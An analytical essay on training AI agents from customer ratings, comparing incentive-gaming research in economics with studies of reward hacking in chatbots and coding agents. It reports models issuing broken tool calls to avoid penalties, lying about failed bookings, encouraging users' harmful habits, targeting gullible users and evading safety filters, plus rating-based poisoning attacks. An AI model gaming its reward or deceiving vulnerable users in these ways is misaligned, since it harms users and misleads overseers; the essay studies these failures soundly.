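Users left hearts on about 0.1% of messages. The team collected a million messages, chosen so that 10% had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict which ones would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from real users.

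The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The training reward for all three put a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as judged by reward models built from annotators' work. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each version then answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
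|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score fell by about 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company.

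The reward model learned to score farewells highly because people tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. A farewell usually appears because the user is already leaving, but the chatbot could produce one at any time, and it began to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. It told one user who greeted it that it had been nice chatting, and it repeatedly answered "Bye!" to another who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, since a question keeps the conversation open.

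The extra farewells can explain only a little of the increase in hearts. At the higher weight, every 100,000 messages included 2,080 more farewells and received about 28 more hearts. If a farewell gets a heart 0.2% of the time and an average message 0.1%, the extra farewells account for about two of those 28 hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone. Removing every needless "bye" would therefore fix the visible fault but leave most of what training had changed.

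The Meta team argues that a moderate weight works. At 0.1, the model received more hearts and became slightly less helpful, and the team saw none of the repeated goodbyes it found at 0.3. The team reports that simply trying several weights limited the problem effectively, though it doesn't claim to have solved it.

The case is reasonable for a chatbot meant to be pleasant company, but the figures are less reassuring than the summary. A third of the weight still produced more than 60% of the increase in farewells, all of the increase in safety violations and the same fall in follow-up questions. The gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%, and even at face value it amounts to about ten more hearts per 100,000 messages. An agent handling refunds often needs to ask which order the customer means, so halving its questions would be a large loss for such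 a small gain.

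## How agents game the measure

Workers can also raise their scores by exploiting how an employer measures the work, without doing it better or charming anyone. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, describes a large insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little complained, while those who received too much often kept quiet. The doctor's statement often didn't show which of two operations had taken place, and writing to ask would have lowered the share of claims paid within two days, which the company also measured. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

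A refund agent trained on complaints would probably learn the same rule, since few customers complain that a refund was too large.

The insurer's pay system made matters worse. Outstanding employees got a 5% raise, almost everyone else got 4%, and those guilty of gross negligence got 3%, so careless payments cost an employee very little. But employees lost the whole raise if they were absent or late three times within six months, so the company got attendance rather than the performance it had hoped for.

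Kerr attributes such failures partly to managers' fondness for simple numbers and partly to some parts of a job being easier to see than others. The evidence is a collection of cases, and not all of them prove the point. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incompetent and $125 for finding the person competent, and 570 of 598 cases in 1993 ended in a finding of incapacity. The difference in fees may not explain that result, since most people who reach such a hearing could really be incapacitated, and Kerr gives no figures from a county that paid the same for either finding.

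### Paying for one task when there are several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) develops a theory of the problem. In its model, a worker has several tasks, and the burden of working depends only on the total attention given to them. Extra pay for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The paper's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity, creative thinking and writing. One teacher in South Carolina had already cheated outright, giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

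The theory implies that an employer should offer weaker incentives for an easily measured task if that task competes with others that are hard to measure. In some cases a fixed wage is best, even when the employer has a good measure of part of the work and workers respond strongly to pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a salary. An employer can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another.

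Leaving customers' ratings out of the reward is the developer's equivalent of paying a fixed wage. The agent then keeps the habits it learned in earlier training, so this is a good choice only if those habits are already decent.

*Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (Fay and Kozehgaran, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the surveys that shops send after a visit. The surveys help a business monitor how hard its employees try, but relying on them too heavily can lead it to overlook the quality that matters most to customers in the long run.

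### The angle between pay and value

The economist George Baker worked out how much a flawed measure costs. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker describes a performance measure by two properties: how far it distorts effort and how much risk it involves. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple version that leaves out risk. A worker puts effort *a*ᵢ into each task *i*. The work's true value to the employer and its measured performance are

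$$V = \sum_i f_i a_i, \qquad P = \sum_i g_i a_i,$$

and the worker earns a salary plus a bonus of *b* for each unit of *P*. Effort costs the worker half the sum of the squares of the *a*ᵢ, so each extra unit in a task is harder than the last. The worker does best by choosing

$$a_i = b\,g_i.$$

The true values *f*ᵢ don't appear in this result, because the worker simply follows the weights in the pay formula. Value minus the cost of effort is then highest when

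$$b = \frac{\sum_i f_i g_i}{\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

The weights *f* and *g* can be drawn as two arrows with an angle θ between them. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that even with the best possible bonus, the employer and worker together get only a fraction cos²θ of what a perfect measure would give them.

Suppose a human support worker can answer questions clearly, check that refunds arrive, or steer survey invitations towards happy customers. A unit of effort is worth 3 points to the shop in answers, 4 in checks and nothing in steering. Three measures then compare as follows:

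| Measure | Weight on answers | Weight on checks | Weight on steering | Angle | Share of the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0° | 100% |
| Misses the checks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 53° | 36% |
| Can be steered | 3 | 4 | 5 | 45° | 50% |

The third measure gives answers and checks the right weights, but it loses half the possible gain because the worker can also raise it by steering, which is useless. The gain also depends on the size of the bonus. At *b* = 0.5, the worker's efforts are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which produce 12.5 points of value at a cost of 6.25. At *b* = 1, the value doubles to 25, but the cost of effort also rises to 25, so there is no net gain. If steering did 5 points of harm per unit, perhaps by hiding complaints that managers needed to hear, the angle would be 90° and no bonus would be worth paying.

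Training an AI model resembles this. The penalty for distance from the reference model corresponds to the effort cost, because for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the change. Weakening that penalty is like raising the bonus. Steering surveys wouldn't tire a model, but it would use up part of the change that the penalty allows. For the same total change, the third measure delivers 71% (cos 45°) of the improvement that the perfect measure would.

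A measure can also correlate well with true value and still be a poor basis for rewards. In Gibbons's example, a division's earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together with the economy, even though paying managers for earnings leads them to neglect long-term work. Customers' ratings and verified outcomes may likewise correlate only because easy tasks tend to do well on both. A developer can't infer from that correlation which behaviours will become more common if an agent is trained on the ratings.

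The angle is only a rough guide when the tasks affect one another. In one of Budde's examples, only one of two tasks has any value, but the measure counts both equally. The best bonus yields half of the possible gain if the tasks are independent, and three quarters if work on each task makes the other easier. A developer can't calculate the damage from the reward formula alone, because training an agent to write clearer explanations might also make it check more or less carefully.

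### Trainees and repair customers

Job training provides some of the best field evidence. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, the American government gave bonuses to local agencies whose trainees did well, for example by having a job when they left the programme. The agencies had some freedom to choose when to report a trainee as finished. If a trainee was unemployed on the last day of a course but likely to find work soon, an agency could improve its figures by delaying the report.

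Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies in a training programme reported results strategically to maximise their awards. They also found that this took resources away from useful work and harmed the programme's true goal. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the measures were poor to begin with, because the programme's short-term results were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to its long-term effects on trainees.

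Gaming is hard to observe because the people who do it have reason to hide it. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke suggest comparing how closely a measure tracks the true goal before and after the measure starts to affect pay. A fall in the correlation is a sign of gaming, and their data from a public organisation fit that pattern. A developer could run the same test by checking whether thumbs-up ratings predict successful refunds less well after the agent has trained on them. This would require verified outcomes for a sample of refunds from before and after the training.

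Gibbons also cites Sears, which made customers' approval part of the measure by paying mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Few customers could judge whether a car needed a repair, and mechanics misled them into authorising unnecessary ones. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992, after California officials prepared to close its repair business across the state.

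### Coaching customers and choosing whom to ask

Satisfaction surveys give employees more direct ways to cheat. Harvard Business Review's *The dangers of linking pay to customer feedback* (2011) describes the car-rental company Enterprise, which set its branches goals for the share of customers who said they were completely satisfied. Some branches were rumoured to change a digit or two in unhappy customers' phone numbers so that the survey callers couldn't reach them, which Enterprise treats as grounds for dismissal. Rob Markey, the consultant who wrote the article, also watched a shop clerk circle the survey invitation on some customers' receipts but not others', and explain that a mention by name would earn her an award. A car salesman told Markey that he could lose his bonus and his access to the best cars over a single score below 10 on either of two questions.

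These are anecdotes, and the Enterprise one is a rumour, but the clerk's method would be easy for an AI agent to learn. If 70 of 100 customers are pleased, and 10% of both the pleased customers and the rest leave ratings, 70% of the ratings are positive. If an agent asks for a rating only when the customer sounds pleased, and asking triples the response rate among pleased customers, 87.5% of the ratings are positive, even though the service is the same.

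Gaming is better documented at British universities. The National Student Survey asks students to rate their courses, and the results feed into league tables. Times Higher Education's *NSS manipulation claims ‘raise questions’ about data reliability* (2016) reports that the funding council for England had investigated 30 allegations of improper influence in seven years. Most were about messages to students, such as reminders that employers notice the results, but in six cases the council suspected staff of helping to fill in the survey. The council had finished 27 of the investigations. It suppressed a course's results as unreliable in four of them and demanded specific action from the university in 17.

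Thirty allegations are few for a survey of hundreds of thousands of students. The true number of cases is probably higher, because the council usually asked the accused university to investigate itself.

In one early case, a psychology lecturer at Kingston University reportedly told students that nobody would want to employ them if Kingston came last (Newman, 2008, *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options*). The university expressed regret and called it an isolated incident (*Statement in response to National Student Survey complaint*, 2008). That year, the funding council told London Metropolitan University to investigate a similar claim. The university's business school had asked staff to show students a slide about how their answers affected the reputation of their degrees, according to *Probe ordered into 'manipulation'* (Attwood, 2008).

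The students in these cases had their own interest in a high score, as does a customer whose refund breaks the shop's rules. The students weren't deceived about the quality of their teaching. More honest or more attentive raters wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, because they too would know what they were doing.

*Side Payments in Marketing* (1997), by John Hauser, Duncan Simester and Birger Wernerfelt, shows that when one group of employees rates another, the employees being rated almost always have an incentive to offer the raters something in return for a good rating. In theory, the firm can avoid losing money by redesigning its rewards to account for such deals. An AI agent that can issue refunds or vouchers can offer customers similar deals with the company's money, and the company can't account for deals it doesn't know about.

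The same three researchers had earlier made a case for tying pay to customer satisfaction in *Customer Satisfaction Incentives* (1994). They point out that employees may care less about the future than the firm does, so the firm can use customers' reactions to see whether employees are neglecting long-term work. How much weight satisfaction should have depends on how precisely the firm can measure it and how short-sighted the employees are. Markey also thinks most companies should link pay to customers' scores once they have a reliable measure. He reports that Enterprise's staff came to trust the company's measure after it had improved the measure and learned to prevent gaming.

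### Cursor's five-hour training loop

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on customers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company does this and what happened. Like other developers, Cursor had trained the agent mainly in simulated coding environments. A simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite closely, but copying the programmer is much harder, so Cursor added training on real use.

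Each cycle begins with billions of tokens of interactions between users and the current version of Composer. Software in the editor records what users do, and Cursor's systems turn these reactions into reward. The training program then adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor runs a set of tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if it hasn't become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so customers can get several new versions in a day.

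Speed matters because the model learning from customers' reactions is then the same one they reacted to, or almost the same. This avoids most of the difficulty of learning from ratings of an older version. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is still noisy and each update needs a large batch of data.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among users who let the editor choose a model. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are useful gains for a commercial product, though Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. Only the delay is independent of users' reactions, since the other two results are customer evaluations much like the ones the model trained on.

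### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer soon began exploiting gaps in how Cursor calculated the reward. The agent must issue a correctly formatted tool call to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and an example discarded because of a broken call scores 0. If the agent has a 30% chance of success on a task, an honest attempt scores −0.4 on average, so the agent does better by making a broken call. If a broken call also scores −1, an honest attempt is better whenever the agent has any chance of success. Cursor made essentially this fix by counting broken calls as negative examples.

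Training could strengthen a behaviour that never appears in the training data, probably because penalties on honest failures make valid calls less likely and so make broken calls more likely. If an agent starts with 95% valid calls and 5% broken ones, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of a valid call. If penalties halve those odds four times, broken calls rise to 46%, although no broken call was ever rewarded.

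The closest human counterpart to Composer's behaviour is the Enterprise branch that altered phone numbers. In both cases, bad results dropped out of the data before they were counted. The job-training agencies did something milder when they delayed officially recording trainees until their results improved. But the branch staff had to understand the survey and decide to cheat, while Composer's behaviour could arise from a few accidental broken calls and a training program that penalised everything else. The threat of dismissal can discourage staff from cheating, but with an agent, a developer has to find and fix the flaw in the training program.

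The second hack was harder to recognise. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a clarifying question instead of writing any. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

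Whether an agent asks too much or too little depends on what the measure penalises. Kerr's doctors lean towards treating healthy patients as sick, because that usually carries little risk and may earn them more, whereas telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong risks guilt, embarrassment and a lawsuit. The insurance staff, by contrast, seldom wrote to ask for clarification because it would have slowed them down. Meta's chatbots, trained on users' heart reactions, also asked fewer questions, and said "bye" too often.

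Avoiding risky edits can also make the results of an A/B test look better. For example, an agent might receive 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones. If it edits the code every time, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones, 80% of its edits survive. If it answers half of the risky requests with a question instead, 84% of its edits survive, but users keep 76 edits instead of 80. Nothing suggests that Cursor's 2.28% gain arose this way, but a developer who tracks only the survival rate could mistake an agent that avoids risky edits for one that edits better.

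### When real users expose a hack

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use creates more opportunities for hacking, since every step from recording a reaction to calculating the reward can contain a gap. But they argue that it also makes hacks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

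This argument is reasonable for failures that users notice quickly and that are reported to someone who can act on them. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets a broken tool call can see that nothing has happened. Someone who is asked a third needless question will probably complain or do the work by hand. A simulated user might accept either failure without complaint, especially if its designer didn't anticipate that behaviour.

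Both hacks developed in a system that was already learning from real users, but users' annoyance didn't correct either one by itself. Cursor's filter discarded the evidence of broken calls before it could affect the reward. Cursor found the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and engineers then had to change the reward.

The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues state. The reward doesn't do this when users can't see the failure, as with false approval of a refund that never arrived. Similarly, code with a security flaw can count as a success for months if its owner doesn't notice the flaw.

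Composer's users typically react within an hour of an edit, so the reward also doesn't reflect problems that appear later, such as code that is hard to maintain. Cursor expects longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help with faults the user can see in the finished work.

Users also won't report a hack that benefits them, such as a refund that breaks the shop's rules. These hacks harm the company or its other customers, whose reactions never enter the reward.

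Simulations can expose some of these failures better than real users can, because their designers can record the correct result. Kongsilp's experiments revealed false approvals only because the simulated shop and airline kept records that the customers couldn't see. Cursor's tests catch some of these failures before each release, but a new version can pass them even if it has learned a hack the tests don't cover.

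### Models trained to win over an audience

A simulated audience without such records can teach a model to invent facts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for customers, voters and readers. The title refers to a god associated with sacrifice, and means sacrificing good behaviour for competitive success.

The experiments used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 real documents, and a model wrote two messages from each one. GPT-4o mini then played twenty people with different life stories, who read both messages, explained their thoughts and chose one. These simulated people didn't see the original document, so they couldn't check claims against it.

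One training method fine-tuned the model on the message that the majority preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what each person had thought of the two messages. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new documents per task and had GPT-4o compare each message with its source. With text feedback, the results were as follows:

| Task and fault | Model | Change in win rate (points) | Fault before training | Fault after training |
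|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The win rate compares the trained model with the original, so +5.9 means the trained model won 55.9% of the contests. Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more in social media posts. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. All this happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

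Most of the faults were rare, so the relative increases make the changes sound more dramatic than they were. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, which is still a large change. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14%, from about 23 pitches to 27. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs this 14% increase with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. In the run that gained 6.3 points, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the same messages.

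El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred those from Llama with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is good evidence that persuasion learned from simulated customers works on people, but it doesn't show that deception persuaded them. The share of misleading pitches had risen by about 0.3 percentage points, so even if people had preferred every additional one, these pitches would account for less than 0.2 of the roughly 6 points gained. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, and the false claims look more like a by-product than the main reason the model did better.

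The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with simple profiles of age, sex, education, income and place of residence, misrepresentation still rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Both models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. The experiment shows that rewarding what an audience chooses can increase false claims without anyone asking for them, though not in every setting.

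El and Zou note that real users may reduce the problem because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims. A buyer who unpacks the watch case can feel that it isn't silicone and return it. But if the shop rewards its sales agent at the moment of purchase, the return comes too late to affect the reward.

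## Singling out customers who are easy to please

Each message in *Moloch's Bargain* had to win over a whole audience, whereas a support agent talks to one customer at a time and may know a good deal about that person. Training on ratings can therefore teach the agent to behave differently with each kind of customer, including being dishonest with the few who rate dishonest answers highly.

### One customer in fifty

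Suppose the shop's rules require an agent to refuse refunds to 1,000 customers. Of these, 980 see through a false promise that the money is coming, so they give it two stars and an honest refusal four. The other 20 are more trusting, and give the false promise five stars and the honest refusal two. These 20 are gameable, meaning that an agent can get good ratings from them by behaving harmfully.

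| What the agent does | Rating from the 980 | Rating from the 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone honestly | 4 | 2 | 3.96 |
| Makes everyone a false promise | 2 | 5 | 2.06 |
| Makes only the 20 a false promise | 4 | 5 | 4.02 |

An agent that can't tell customers apart gets its best ratings by being honest, but one that can gains 0.06 stars by lying to the 20 who are gameable. The gain is tiny, but no lower ratings offset it, because the agent makes no false promises to the other 980. If only 2 customers in 1,000 were gameable, the gain would be a tenth as large, but lying to them would still raise the agent's ratings.

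The developer sees the average rise slightly. Someone who reads 100 random conversations can expect to find about two lies and has a 13% chance of finding none. The lies look like ordinary mistakes.

The agent also has to recognise the 20 gameable customers. Lying gains three stars with a gameable customer and loses two with anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the customer is more than 40% likely to be gameable. Since only 2% of customers are, a single clue would have to be about 33 times as common among them as among the rest to reach that threshold. Two independent clues, each six times as common, would also be enough. Being rare therefore gives gameable customers some protection when the agent knows little about them, but a stored profile or a long conversation weakens it.

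### Four simulated services

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training finds such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round it talked to users played by a language model, which also scored its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on these labels with KTO, then repeated the process with the updated model.

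Selecting only the conversations with the highest or lowest ratings can overrepresent a small group of users. Suppose 2% of users have conversations that always get the highest ratings. If a developer uses the top sixteenth of conversations across all users as positive examples, that 2% would supply about a third of them.

The experiments covered four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations:

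| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants approval for a habit such as gambling, drinking or violence | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice | The user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
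| Politics | The user asks a loaded political question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user could be gamed. Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme, even though the method could reinforce only replies the model happened to produce.

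In the booking setting, users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned an error. The model learned to respond to errors by claiming that it had made the booking, questioning whether the trip was a good idea, or asking for more details as if it hadn't yet tried to book. This is again the problem of unseen outcomes, which lets a model game the ratings of any customer, even a sensible one.

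### Finding the gameable 2%

Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably don't want a chatbot to encourage it. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into gameable users, who rewarded approval of their habit, and others, who rewarded appropriate advice. The model saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

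When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while treating the other 98% properly. The gameable users received almost as much harmful advice as when they made up a larger share. In a run with 10% gameable users, the model told a man with a methamphetamine addiction that he needed a small dose to keep his job. It behaved safely when given a profile with the character traits of the other group.

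The model can also learn to target gameable users from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In one follow-up, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the red group even faster. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with other users, even though the other users neither benefited from this behavior nor had rewarded it.

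These follow-ups are weaker evidence about rare users than they appear. In the run with 2% gameable users, the model was given explicit notes about character, and in the runs with fainter clues, half of the users were gameable. Williams and colleagues expect the 75% and 20% figures to change with the proportion of gameable users, and the 40% threshold above suggests that faint clues would lead to much less targeting if those users were rare. Gameable customers of a real service may well be both rare and hard to recognise, and the experiments provide little evidence about that combination.

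### Tests that barely moved

Developers would normally check a new model with standard tests. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. The test questions contain no sign that the user is gameable, so they don't trigger the behaviour.

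The behaviour itself was not confined to the training situations. For example, a model trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers told the model to think before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it sometimes showed a willingness to deceive. Nobody had trained it on such reasoning. A reviewer looking only for bad intentions would often not find them.

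A reader commenting on a blog post with the same title suggested including each user's stored profile in the tests. One of the researchers replied that this could be cheap enough to do regularly and would probably catch some but not all of the harm.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data, from HH-RLHF and the similar PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. This slightly reduced harm in some settings but did little in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Scores on the standard tests did improve, so the model looked safer without treating gameable users much better.

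The researchers then had GPT-4o mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the positive examples. One version of the filter used a general instruction, and another used a list of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed everything above 2, and a fourth used the harmful conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting, and filtering failed in two ways.

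In conversations about therapy and politics, the filter detected most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned the behaviour from the replies that passed. Slightly more indulgent replies among these got higher ratings, so the model became increasingly indulgent. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting almost all of the model's therapy conversations. It could therefore have blocked most of the harmful replies before users saw them, even though it didn't stop the model from learning to write them.

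In booking and advice, the filter often missed the harm. It had access to the failed booking and instructions to treat hiding an error as deception, so the model stopped claiming success but learned to talk users out of booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the work, Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The model replied that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested starting with something shorter. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, since training still rewards the model for avoiding bad news after it stops lying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that training models to be truthful can accidentally reward subtler deception.

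A listener asked Carroll whether a developer could train a model to identify gameable users and exclude their ratings. Carroll thought the trained models might already contain information about which traits mattered, but had not worked out an answer. Exclusion might help in therapy talk, where few users are gameable, but it would be useless in the booking setting because it would exclude everyone.

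### Objections and newer evidence

The simulated users are the most obvious weakness. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the risk had a good experience and rated the assistant higher afterwards. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic, but reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can arise, not to measure how often it does. They add that only a small minority of real users has to reward manipulation for it to arise.

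The blog post argues that the number of ratings from gameable customers probably matters more than their share of all ratings, just as a model can learn about Paris from a small fraction of its training text. If 2% of customers are gameable and 7% of them leave a rating, a million conversations still yield 1,400 such ratings. The argument is convincing about numbers, but the gameable users in the simulation all rewarded the same behaviour, and real ones may not.

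The model was also small, even for 2024. The researchers found similar harm with three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. They expect models to learn manipulation more effectively with better training methods, though their attempts with conversations of up to ten turns were unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

Real users seem to reward some harmful conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's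 advice in ways they often regretted.

These figures support the idea that a vulnerable minority exists and that harmful conversations can earn approval. They don't show that ratings caused the harm or that the model had learned to pick out vulnerable people. Users chose whether to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 invented requests, it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged harmful replies, so adding such a reward might not offset the effect of users' ratings.

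Newer models can use a customer's weakness when they have a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's assistant and secretly told them to promote an option they would not otherwise have recommended. Each customer mentioned a difficulty, such as being short of money, or said the opposite. Fourteen models promoted the company's choice, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so.

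Across the nine open models, the share of replies that used the customer's situation as pressure was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers mentioned money trouble than when they said money was no problem. For distress, the increase was 6.7 points. The newest Gemini model in the study showed increases of 21.6 and 19.4 points, respectively. But the open models put less pressure on customers who said they understood little than on those who claimed to know the subject. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol showed no significant targeting of vulnerable customers, so newer models don't inevitably behave this way.

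The goal came from an instruction rather than ratings, so this doesn't replicate the training experiment, but it does support the doubts about filters. When Jiang and colleagues asked general-purpose models to tell exploitative replies from other sales talk, the models averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the purpose reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% with the customer's message, but they missed more cases when the customer was vulnerable. Ratings may not reveal the problem either. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues cite, AI advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants rated them as helpful.

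Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with real users, by training a model on their ratings and then checking how it treats different groups. Meta's training on heart reactions came closest, but the faults that *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes are general friendliness and needless goodbyes, not the targeting of particular people.

### What memory adds

The profiles in Williams and colleagues' experiments represented what an assistant might learn about a user over long use. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. An assistant may remember a customer's job, health, opinions and earlier complaints. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

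Later studies of memory have mostly had similar results. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that profiles built from real use were associated with more agreement in most of the models trained as assistants. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, perhaps because it was poor at building profiles. Context about the user didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1 either.

How the assistant stores its memories also affects how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems, using invented conversations in which the user held a mistaken belief. The memory systems led to more sycophancy than access to the chat history did. The step that extracts notes from a conversation accounted for much of the increase, possibly because a short note keeps the user's opinion but drops the discussion around it. *PersistBench* (2026) defines this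 failure as a stored belief or trait swaying the answer to a question that should not depend on it.

None of these studies trained a model on customers' ratings. But they show that assistants already answer differently depending on what they remember, and training on ratings could reinforce those differences.

### Customers who rate with a purpose

The gameable customers described so far rate sincerely. Others use ratings to change what the agent does. A rival might praise bad advice, a prankster might reward nonsense, and a customer might give every refusal a low rating, hoping the agent will make an exception to a rule.

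Customers who want rules bent can teach an agent to bend them, even if they are few and have no plan to do so. Suppose 2% of customers ask for refunds that the rules forbid, and give five stars if they get one and one star if they don't. The other 98% rate the agent on different requests, so their ratings provide almost no evidence about how to handle forbidden refunds. Every rating of a request for a forbidden refund then rewards paying it, and an agent that recognises these requests can learn to pay without changing how it treats anyone else.

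Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied whether users can deliberately mislead a model only by writing prompts and rating its replies. In one experiment, 200 of 2,000 ratings favoured false claims about imaginary things, such as a made-up animal. After training with KTO, the model chose the false claim in 51% or 65% of two-option questions, depending on the form of the attack, up from 5%.

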